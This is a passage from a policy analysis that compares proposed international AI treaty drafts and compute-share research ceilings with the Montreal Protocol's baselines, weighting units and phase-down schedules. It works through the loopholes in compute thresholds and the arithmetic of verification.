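MIRI concedes that good data can make a smaller run beat a larger one, and says its agreement limits improvements in data "to some extent". Developers must show inspectors all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the whitelist applies to methods of selecting and generating data. But a company could build a better dataset without inventing a new method. It could pay 10,000 doctors and engineers to write worked solutions for two years, then train on them with the approved methods of 2025. The resulting model could be much better than older ones even if the company stayed under the cap. The draft doesn't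 address this case.

Aguirre's wider count includes the computing used to prepare data but stops at any significant human contribution, so the doctors' work adds no operations there either.

If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, a research ban aimed mainly at algorithms would leave the larger source of improvement unrestricted. The drafters could give inspectors explicit authority to refuse a training run because its data is too good, or list approved datasets alongside approved methods. Either rule would be awkward to apply because there is no standard measure of data quality. Either would also restrict harmless projects that need good data, such as a hospital's model.

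### Running finished models

MIRI's training caps don't count inference. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at half its peak 16-bit speed, performs about 4.3 × 10^24 operations a day. Each day, the operator could legally use about four times as much computing to run existing models as the caps allow in total for training a new one.

Scher and colleagues chose this deliberately. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their work to advance superintelligence substantially. They argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an old one is not doing dangerous research. They warn that controls on inference would be more invasive, and might become impossible if capabilities kept growing before an agreement took effect.

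The proposed agency may restrict how fast chips calculate, how quickly they read memory and how much data they exchange. These restrictions are meant to separate inference from training, not to limit the amount of inference. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so an operator with slow cables can run models but can't easily train them.

Reinforcement learning weakens this separation, because chips joined by slow cables can still generate the model's attempts at a task. A large data centre could produce the attempts and a much smaller group of chips could learn from them. The drafters' notes on this rule don't mention reinforcement learning. To detect such training, inspectors would have to look at what the model was writing and where the text went, which is much more intrusive than measuring a cable.

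How much this omission matters depends on what extra inference can achieve. Models that reason for longer before answering do better on hard problems, so a developer can make up for less training with more inference. The catch-up analysis's author considers the cost of inference a minor concern because it is small compared with the budgets of many malicious users, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader who criticised the analysis replied that costs still matter for the most valuable tasks.

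The $24 example seems to me to be wrong as reassurance about a treaty, whatever its merits in measuring progress.

If a harmful act takes very little computing, no limit on inference would prevent it, and the only protection is to keep models capable of it from being built or spreading. Aguirre's speed limit, which mainly restrains huge groups of agents, would not affect one person with a dangerous model and a small budget.

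### Models that already exist

If a model is older than the agreement, MIRI counts only the training added afterwards. A developer could take a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, add 9 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training and remain within the limits. Aguirre would count all of the model's training, so the same model would already be at half of his cap of 10^27 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues admit this gap and rely on the lower cap on post-training to limit it. But people can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, for instance by writing better instructions or connecting it to other software. The draft leaves such techniques out of its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Its notes on banned research include better algorithms for inference, so the agreement might ban inventing new techniques even though it allows the use of known ones.

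Old models also help people train new ones, chiefly through distillation, which is one reason catching up is so fast. States could respond by restricting who may use the strongest privately held models to generate training data, which the training limits don't do. This wouldn't affect models whose weights are already public.

Aguirre would apply safety rules to models with public weights, without exemption, and have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. He also thinks privately held models will spread unless their security is very good. These rules would apply to new releases, so they also come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

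### Small clusters and ordinary computers

A group of sixteen H100-equivalents may stay outside the monitoring system. Of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 60,000 groups of sixteen. The MIRI draft relies on informants and sales records to detect owners who link such groups or train illegally on them.

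Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards and general-purpose processors (CPUs), and say further research is needed on whether these could undermine an agreement. Their hopeful conclusion about controlling declared chips under a low threshold holds only if the rules apply to AI accelerators alone. Older and general-purpose chips lack the built-in security features that some of the monitoring would use.

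The MIRI draft is unclear about whether CPUs count towards its limits. It defines a covered cluster as a set of "AI chips", which suggests that they don't. But its notes extend the rules to any chip that an owner could configure for AI, and mention that an intelligence agency's data centre might exceed 16 H100-equivalents while doing nothing related to AI. If CPUs count, a bank or a weather service with enough ordinary servers would have to admit inspectors. If they don't, a state could train AI on undeclared CPUs, though very inefficiently. The draft controls exports of non-AI chips made with fairly modern technology to countries outside the agreement, but doesn't restrict trade in them among members.

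Ordinary computers matter more as training methods improve. One RTX 5090 gaming card, running for a year at half its top 16-bit speed, performs about 6.6 × 10^21 operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a year-long run on that card could match a present-day run of 10^24 operations in about four and a half years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take under three. The trend is clear, but these times are probably too short. The card's 32 GB of memory holds a model of only about 2 billion weights during ordinary training, and better methods seem to help small runs less than large ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

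Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. With methods improving threefold a year, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls almost fourfold each year. The paper concludes that a monitoring system must either expand over time or start out large. MIRI instead proposes banning the research behind both trends.

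### AI that needs few chips

Every draft assumes that dangerous AI will come from large training runs. Scher and colleagues say their agreement "would not be robust" to the success of other approaches, which would probably need far less computing. They name several, including systems modelled on the brain, programs that evolve by trial and error, and the older method of writing explicit rules. People learn from far less text than today's models do, which the drafters take as a sign that much more efficient methods are possible.

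The agreement's main protection here is legal. It prohibits superintelligence "by any means" and defines AI broadly enough to include approaches not yet invented. The drafters admit that the definition may be too broad, since it might cover spelling checkers. The agency could add new fields to the list of restricted research, but enforcement would be very hard because a project of this kind might involve a few people with ordinary computers, with no cluster, power bill or chip purchase to reveal them.

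The limits also miss some narrow systems that already exist. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below every threshold in every draft, yet AlphaFold does its task better than any person. A system of similar size that designed viruses could be extremely dangerous while being far from superintelligent.

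Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The MIRI agreement encourages research on applications such as drug discovery but contains no stricter rules for dangerous ones. The omission is defensible because the treaty is about superintelligence, but governments shouldn't expect its training limits to protect them from biological weapons.

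### Is a rough measure good enough for a ban?

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an early critique of the thresholds then entering law. MIRI cites the paper when conceding three weaknesses in its own limits: computing tracks capability only roughly, how post-training and inference add to capability is poorly understood, and the rules for counting operations are unsettled.

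Later work has made the first of these weaknesses look worse. In 2024 a regulator could plan around a single well-known rate of about threefold a year. The estimates of 2025 and 2026 are mostly higher, differ from one another by a factor of ten or more, and don't settle whether algorithms, data or scale was responsible. Regulators can't correct this threshold on a schedule, as they could if it tracked capability poorly but predictably, because nobody knows how large the correction should be.

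Better methods, better data, extra inference, old models, small clusters and unfamiliar kinds of AI can all cause a computing threshold to miss dangerous models. Defenders of thresholds usually reply that computing is only a first filter, after which evaluators can clear the harmless models, but nobody examines the models that the filter lets through. A few misses are less serious under a reporting rule, since regulators may learn of a dangerous model in some other way and still act, than under a ban, which has to work before the model exists. Any miss under a ban could allow a model that the treaty was written to prevent.

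The monitored band in the MIRI agreement helps somewhat. Within it, computing is a first filter, and the agency would learn from a surprisingly capable model that methods or data had improved. The filter still misses everything below 10^22 FLOP.

MIRI's better defence is that computing tracks capability more closely when methods stand still, as they would under its research ban. This is probably true, but it makes the cap depend on the ban, which is the part of the agreement that inspectors can verify least. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations with the methods in use when the agreement begins. If research continued despite the ban and made methods three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would block that system for a little over six years. The cap would last just under four years at sixfold annual progress and a little over two at twentyfold. Aguirre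 would regard even two years as valuable time. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which no fixed cap on operations can provide unless the research ban works.

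## Limits on the share of computing used for AI research

A training cap limits the size of each run but not the research that makes later runs more effective. In 2026 several writers proposed limiting the computing used for such research. Under their plans, an AI company could use only a certain percentage of its computing to make models more capable, whether in one huge run or in thousands of small experiments.

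Larsen and Dean give the fullest version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a group known for detailed scenarios of AI development. They estimate that a ceiling of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. (The term means a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress feeds on itself.)

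The case for limiting research as well as training runs is that better methods would accumulate unused if only the runs were delayed. Lifland (2026) describes this "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Progress could then come suddenly when regulators approve new runs, and rivals could steal the methods in the meantime. This objection applies to Aguirre's cap because his plan doesn't ban research.

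### Measuring the share

The company first logs every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log also records the owner, chip type, code and datasets. It links the job to any AI agent that started it and any further jobs it launched. For a customer's request, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the material is later used for training.

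The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models internally to help with any of these. Chips that are switched off, broken or held as spares count as idle.

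Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a deliberately overbroad one, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing a dangerous one. They prefer exempting some work to the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does. The exemptions are meant to let companies put their remaining computing into safety, and to let outsiders keep access to the models and learn what the models can do. If the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both.

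Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves to a 20% ceiling.

| Use of computing | No ceiling | 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
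| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to Larsen and Dean's capability totals of 66% and 20%. The 1% is the remainder after their other figures. Customer work that feeds into training counts toward the capability totals because it helps build the next model. Of the 46 percentage points that the ceiling frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to safety and other research.

The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. The projects would be chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for those that use more computing. An independent auditor would check the report. Larsen and Dean suggest first including the report in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving it to a channel with real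 legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

Like the treaty drafts, the percentage ceiling also requires an inventory of chips, which auditors would have to verify because the company could do prohibited research on chips it had not reported. Larsen and Dean consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for AI research could be using 21%.

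### A company with three kinds of chip

Suppose a company has 100,000 each of the H100, Google's TPU v7 and the GB300. Epoch AI rates the TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents by its 8-bit speed, and the same method gives 2.5 for a GB300. The company's total is 100,000 + 230,000 + 250,000, or 580,000 H100-equivalents. Over two weeks that comes to about 195 million H100-equivalent hours.

| Situation | Total H100-equivalents | Capability share | Capability computing, H100-equivalents |
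|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ceiling | 580,000 | 66% | 383,000 |
| Ceiling, same chips | 580,000 | 20% | 116,000 |
| Ceiling, twice the chips | 1,160,000 | 20% | 232,000 |
| No ceiling, twice the chips | 1,160,000 | 66% | 766,000 |

The ceiling cuts the company's research computing by 70% at first. When the company doubles its chips, its research computing doubles too, but it is still 39% less than before the cut.

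Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates worldwide growth at about 3.3-fold a year. If a company growing at that rate cut the share of its computing used for research from 66% to 20%, it would return to its original amount of research computing in a year, or in about 15 months with a 15% ceiling. The ceiling would still limit the company, because its research computing would have grown more than threefold without one. But a government that wanted to keep research computing at the lower level would have to keep reducing the percentage.

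Percentages also depend on how much each chip counts. Suppose the company does all its capability work on 46,400 of its GB300s, which equal 116,000 H100s by 8-bit speed, exactly 20% of the total. By highest TPP, each GB300 counts as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5, and the capability share rises to about 25%. Counting every chip as one gives about 15%. The same allocation of chips could therefore comply with or exceed a 20% ceiling depending on the conversion ratios, so a regulator should choose them, not the companies. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders redo the calculation.

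TPP measures a chip's top speed, while weighted GPU-hours also include how long the company used it. Neither measures how much arithmetic the chip did. If better software lets chips run at 50% of their top speed instead of 30%, researchers get two-thirds more operations from the same number of GPU-hours. But an auditor counting GPU-hours doesn't need to decide which operations in a run to count or how to convert between number formats, two problems that make a cap in FLOP difficult to apply.

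The ceiling allows very large training runs. Running at half their top 16-bit speed, 116,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's training cap in about five hours and Aguirre's in about 200 days.

### How much slower research would be

A published model of AI research gives a rough check on the estimated delay of a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt that combines the labour of people and AI systems with the computing for experiments:

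software progress per year ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If a ceiling cuts the research share from 66% to 15% and labour stays the same, progress falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51% of its former speed. A milestone that was a year away would then take about two years to reach, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. A 20% ceiling would leave progress at 58% of its former speed. The possible auditing error makes little difference, since a company that really used 21% would progress at about 60%.

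The delay could be longer, because AI agents now do some of the research and the computing that runs them counts towards the ceiling. In the extreme case, where AI does all the research and its labour falls in proportion to the computing, progress would drop to 23% of its former speed. The delay could also be shorter, because chip stocks keep growing. Research that was already accelerating would reach the milestone sooner than a constant rate implies.

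Tadepalli also makes a more direct argument for restricting research computing. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument is plausible, but it is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on a record of how much computing its researchers used.

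A ceiling would do little to stop the smallest experiments. A company with 116,000 H100-equivalents for research could repeat the largest experiment in the study of transformers described earlier about five million times a day. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That seems reasonable for routine research, since companies have to test most of their promising ideas at a larger scale, but it would be a mistake if a small team found another advance as important as the transformer.

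Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their plan, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

### Alternatives to a single ceiling

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), an earlier plan from the same group, set minimum shares for other uses instead of a maximum for capability research. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. The company in the example above has 7% of its computing idle, which already exceeds that 5%, so the minimums would have to apply only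 to chips in use.

The publication rule is meant to avoid the difficult task of separating safety research from capability research. Auditors would check that the company had published its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work, because its competitors could read the results. The rule is easier to enforce than one that requires judging each project's purpose, but it could also spread useful methods to companies that aren't covered.

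Lifland and colleagues describe several other policies, from simple to difficult:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing for customers
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors

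They consider the risk limit best in principle because it would let a company move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But it depends on subjective estimates, which a careless or malicious government could abuse. A percentage of GPU-hours is a cruder measure, but two auditors are much more likely to agree on it.

Some people support a delay before companies can use their newest models for research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the users elifland and romeo (2026) judge a ceiling on research computing to be as good as such a delay or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the ceiling slows research immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits.

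The Institute for Progress (IFP) would move resources away from automated AI research only after a specified risk threshold is crossed. It accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than today. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers adjustable restrictions on research computing to a complete pause, arguing that a pause doesn't give society the most time at the critical levels of capability.

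An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives reason to doubt that computing for extra safety research should come from capability research. Gan compares ways of providing this computing while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best of the tested policies that also cut capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

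This doesn't show that a ceiling would be useless, because Gan's model sets a deadline for every level of capability and so limits how much any policy can gain from delay. Larsen and Dean want delay because it would give governments time to act. But the model suggests that safety research should get a larger share of the freed computing than in Larsen and Dean's example, where it gets 7 of the 46 points.

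### From US companies to Plan A

Both plans target US companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing those companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. They consider the same policies, with some changes, promising for an international agreement, and want countries to move to such an agreement as early as possible.

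A single percentage for every country would be hard to negotiate. If American companies had ten times as many chips as Chinese ones and both countries accepted a ceiling of 20%, the American companies could still use ten times as much computing for research. China would have reason to ask for a higher percentage or a fixed amount. An agreement would also have to cover chips owned by governments, which don't file reports with California or investors.

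Plan A is the AI Futures Project's international proposal. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommended course of events in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the plan centres on a joint system of AI regulation. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing.

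The plan relies on large data centres being easy to declare. They would hold about 99% of the computing relevant to AI, although the remaining 1% could still be many chips. Monitoring looks affordable, since the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Plan A would slow software progress but let the number of chips grow, whereas the MIRI agreement restricts both research and chips. Continued growth would help enforcement in one way, because a hidden project with 100,000 chips would fall steadily further behind declared projects. Under a halt, such a project might overtake them.

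The growth is also the plan's main danger, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, developers could use all the new chips at once, and an intelligence explosion would go much faster than without the deal. A percentage ceiling has the same weakness on a smaller scale. After doubling its chips, the company in the example could raise its research computing from 232,000 to 766,000 H100-equivalents by reassigning them.

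Plan A proposes making the build-up reversible. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or the two countries could build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Both sides would have to trust that the switches worked and that nobody would use them while the deal still held.

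## How far the drafts resemble the ozone treaty's baselines and schedules

A company under a 20% ceiling on AI research can do more research whenever it buys more chips, because the percentage applies to whatever it owns at the time. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoids this problem by setting its limits as percentages of amounts from a fixed past year. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have almost entirely stopped making those chemicals.

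The AI drafts borrow much less from the ozone treaty than its units, limits and technical experts might lead one to expect, and mostly for good reasons.

### How the ozone treaty counts

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the treaty online, and UNEP's *Article 3* page gives the original method of counting. Each country takes the mass of each chemical it produced in a year, multiplies it by the chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP), and adds up the results within a group of chemicals. The total is its calculated level of production. ODP compares the ozone that a kilogram of a chemical destroys with the ozone that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys, so CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. The country treats its imports and exports the same way, then works out its consumption:

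consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. The treaty gives these chemicals ODPs of 1.0 and 0.8, so the country's production was 100,000 × 1.0 + 50,000 × 0.8, or 140,000 weighted tonnes. The country also imported 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which adds 8,000, and exported 20,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which subtracts 20,000. Its consumption was therefore 128,000 weighted tonnes.

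Under the ozone treaty, a tonne of CFC-12 counts as "consumption" in the year it leaves the factory, even if it then sits unused in a warehouse. Officials can therefore check compliance from the records of a few chemical companies and the customs service, without visiting refrigerator owners.

### The 1986 baseline and the cuts

The original schedule, on UNEP's *Article 2* page, first froze CFCs at their 1986 level and then cut them by 20% and 50%. The treaty took effect in January 1989, so the freeze began that July. For the country in the example, the limits in weighted tonnes would be:

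| Start | Share of 1986 level | Consumption | Production | Production with the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 128,000 | 140,000 | 154,000 |
| July 1993 | 80% | 102,400 | 112,000 | 126,000 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 64,000 | 70,000 | 91,000 |

The extra allowance was 10% of 1986 production at first and 15% in the last step. It let manufacturers supply developing countries or take over production from factories elsewhere. Halons were in a separate group, with a freeze from 1992 and no cuts at first.

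The government could choose how to meet each limit. To reach 64,000, the country in the example could halve its use of both chemicals. Or it could keep all 60,000 tonnes of its CFC-113, which count as 48,000, and cut CFC-12 from 80,000 tonnes to 16,000.

The baseline year had already ended when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, so nobody could get a larger allowance by producing more. The negotiators made one exception, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan. A country could add to its baseline the output of factories that it had begun or contracted for before the signing, if its laws had provided for them before 1987. It had to finish the factories by the end of 1990 and keep its yearly consumption to no more than 0.5 kilograms per person.

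Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every step by ten years. A country of 50 million people could use up to 15,000 weighted tonnes a year during the delay. Its later cuts would start from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. When the parties added limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, they again gave developing countries a later baseline, the average for 1995–1998, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

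### Binding changes by vote

The parties can change the ODPs and the size and timing of the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. Under the 1987 rules, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change if the countries in favour account for at least half of all consumption. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developing and industrial countries.

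The parties used this power quickly, replacing the original schedule twice before its 20% cut was due in 1993. In 1990 they agreed to halve CFCs by 1995 and end them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the end date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The 1990 text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints in a compendium of treaties, also allowed 150% of the 1986 level over one 18-month period, which is the same yearly rate as the freeze. The parties needed that period to move from years starting in July to calendar years.

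The parties have been slower to add new chemicals, because they do so through amendments that bind only the countries that ratify them. Even so, a consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), has separate articles for several families of chemicals that the original treaty didn't cover.

### A reference item set at 1

The H100-equivalent works much like ODP. In both units, a familiar item counts as 1 and everything else is rated against it, so an inspector can add up a room of mixed chips as a customs officer adds up a cargo of mixed refrigerants.

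Ozone-depletion potential (ODP) estimates how much a chemical harms the ozone layer, while the H100-equivalent measures a chip's speed. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys about the same amount of ozone whether it leaks from a hospital's refrigerator or a tank's air conditioner. The harm from a chip depends on what its owner runs on it, so the draft by Scher and colleagues needs inspectors inside data centres as well as records of where the chips went.

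The parties to the ozone treaty have even changed the kind of harm they count. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Countries therefore count them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to UNEP's current *Article 3* page. An AI treaty could in principle weight computing in a similar way, for instance by counting each operation ten times if the training data concerned viruses. None of the drafts assigns such weights, and nobody has the measurements to justify any.

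A mistake in a weight also matters less when the limit is a percentage of a baseline. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's weight, its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), from 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes in its baseline year and may now use 75% of that. With the old weight, its limit is 75% of 700, or 525 weighted tonnes. With the new weight, applied to the baseline as well, the limit is 75% of 600, or 450. Both limits allow 750 tonnes of methyl bromide, because it is the only chemical in its group and the weight cancels out.

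A weight matters more in a group of several chemicals, because it affects how much of one chemical a country can trade for another. If scientists raised CFC-113's weight from 0.8 to 1.0, the country in the earlier example could still halve its use of both chemicals and comply. But if it wanted to keep all its CFC-113, it would have to cut CFC-12 to 10,000 tonnes instead of 16,000.

The AI drafts have no such protection because their limits are absolute. Based on speed alone, an owner could keep six of NVIDIA's GB300s undeclared if each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, but only four if each counts as 3.8. An absolute limit therefore needs a correct conversion, or at least one agreed on before anyone builds a cluster.

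### National totals and single runs

The Montreal Protocol limits a country's total annual production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, however many factories it has. The AI drafts mainly limit single training runs and single clusters of chips, so a country could carry out a thousand runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each under the cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would have to approve each run, but no clause limits their total compute.

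Each approach suits the danger it addresses. Ozone loss adds up, so many small leaks do as much damage as one large leak of the same total mass. Separate models that are each too weak to be dangerous probably don't add up to a superintelligence, however many there are. The exception is training that accumulates in one model over many runs, and the drafters should count those runs together.

The consumption formula would also work differently for chips, because they last for years. If a country makes 450,000 H100-equivalents in a year, imports 50,000 and exports 300,000, its consumption is 200,000. If it started with 2 million, it would end the year with 2.2 million and, even after halving its consumption, would have 2.3 million a year later. A limit on consumption would slow the growth of a country's computing capacity, but the capacity wouldn't shrink until old chips wore out.

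The ozone treaty and Scher and colleagues' draft treat non-members similarly. Since 1993, countries in the ozone treaty have been unable to subtract CFC exports to non-members from their own consumption, so those sales count against their allowances. Scher and colleagues go further, with a presumption that any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-member should be refused. Sales of AI chips between members are presumed to be approved. Both treaties' rules give a country that needs the product a reason to join.

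### Fixed numbers instead of a baseline

Every training cap in the drafts is an absolute number. A cap of 10^24 FLOP applies equally to the United States and to a country with no AI industry, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave large producers of CFCs larger allowances than small ones. A similar baseline for AI would give the largest allowances to the countries that have bought the most chips. China would have little reason to accept that, since American companies would keep their lead permanently.

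A baseline for chips would also be hard to establish. In 1987, governments could get production figures from a few chemical companies. Chip manufacturers know how many chips they made, but a national baseline requires knowing where the chips went, and researchers can't trace the owners of more than a fifth of the world's frontier AI chips.

The choice of baseline year would matter much more for AI chips than it did for CFCs, and negotiators would probably spend more time arguing about it than about the percentage cut. CFC production grew by a few per cent a year in the mid-1980s, so a freeze in 1989 at the 1986 level was a modest restriction. AI computing capacity has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, freezing yearly chip production at its level three years earlier would cut it by 97%, and freezing it at the previous year's level would cut it by 70%.

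A past baseline would work better for the research ceilings discussed earlier. If the company in that example were limited to 20% of the computing it had in a fixed year before it doubled its chips, its research ceiling would stay at 116,000 H100-equivalents instead of rising to 232,000. The regulator would not have to keep lowering the percentage to offset new chips.

### Limits on chip production

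No provision in the drafts combines a baseline year with dated cuts. These come closest:

| Provision | Limit | Baseline year | Dated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yearly national production and consumption | 1986 | Freeze, then cuts of 20% and 50% |
| Chip quotas, Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production; no figure | None | None |
| Limit on yearly chip production, Scher and colleagues | Optional; no figure | None | None |
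| Staged declaration, Scher and colleagues | None | None | Yes, for registering clusters |
| Threshold reviews, Miotti | Training cap of 10^24 FLOP | None | Yearly reviews; no planned cuts |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments, such as those of the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, set quotas for high-performance chips and divide them among their manufacturers. The governments would coordinate the quotas through an international agreement or an alliance of chip-producing countries. A company would need a licence to produce chips above set levels. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could face fines, lose its licence or lose access to the machines it needs. Manufacturers would record each batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records.

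The proposal is fairly close to the Montreal Protocol's production limits, but it is modeled on systems that set limits from forecasts rather than past levels. These are the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use, and OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates production. A quota based on need keeps morphine production down because the number of patients who need the drug is fairly stable. But legitimate demand for AI chips has no obvious ceiling, so a quota that followed demand would hardly restrict production unless regulators lowered it based on a separate judgment about risk.

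Al Ramiah and colleagues also don't say what unit the quota would use. If it counted chips, a company could get 2.5 times as much capacity from the same quota by making GB300s instead of H100s, so manufacturers would make every chip as powerful as possible. A quota in H100-equivalents would avoid this.

Scher and colleagues let their agreement's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should allow replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". They don't name a baseline, but allowing replacement implies that it is the stock of chips that exists when the limit begins.

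A limit that only let manufacturers replace old chips would be severe. If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents and each chip lasted five years, replacing them would take 3 million a year. If capacity would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold that year, manufacturers would have made about 37.5 million, so the limit would cut production by 92%.

Montreal's method fits AI best in the production limit, because the danger that limit addresses depends on a national total. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and building a superintelligence before others can stop it. The more chips a country holds, the faster it could build one. They estimate that if states dismantled all existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A schedule of yearly production cuts would move in that direction without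 destroying anything, and each chip not made would help a little, as each tonne of CFC-12 not made did.

The drafters chose not to make the limit compulsory because they think monitoring can keep existing chips safe and they want people to benefit from new ones. That is reasonable if monitoring works, but if it fails, a production schedule would be a better backup than the optional clause, because either the United States or China could block the clause when the other wanted to use it.

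### Dates for declaring clusters

The draft's most detailed timetable is for finding chips. In notes to the article on clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then progressively smaller ones. An appendix gives a faster version that starts with everything above 10,000 on the first day. The table compares that version with the time each cluster would need to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, assuming, as the drafters do, that the chips run FP8 arithmetic at half their top speed.

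| Cluster, H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

For all but the largest clusters, the registration deadline for each size would fall just before a cluster that began training on the first day could exceed the cap. These dates are better justified than most numbers in the drafts. However, chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic could reach the cap in half the time, which would eliminate the margin. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would then reach the cap in about 58 days, well before its deadline on day 100.

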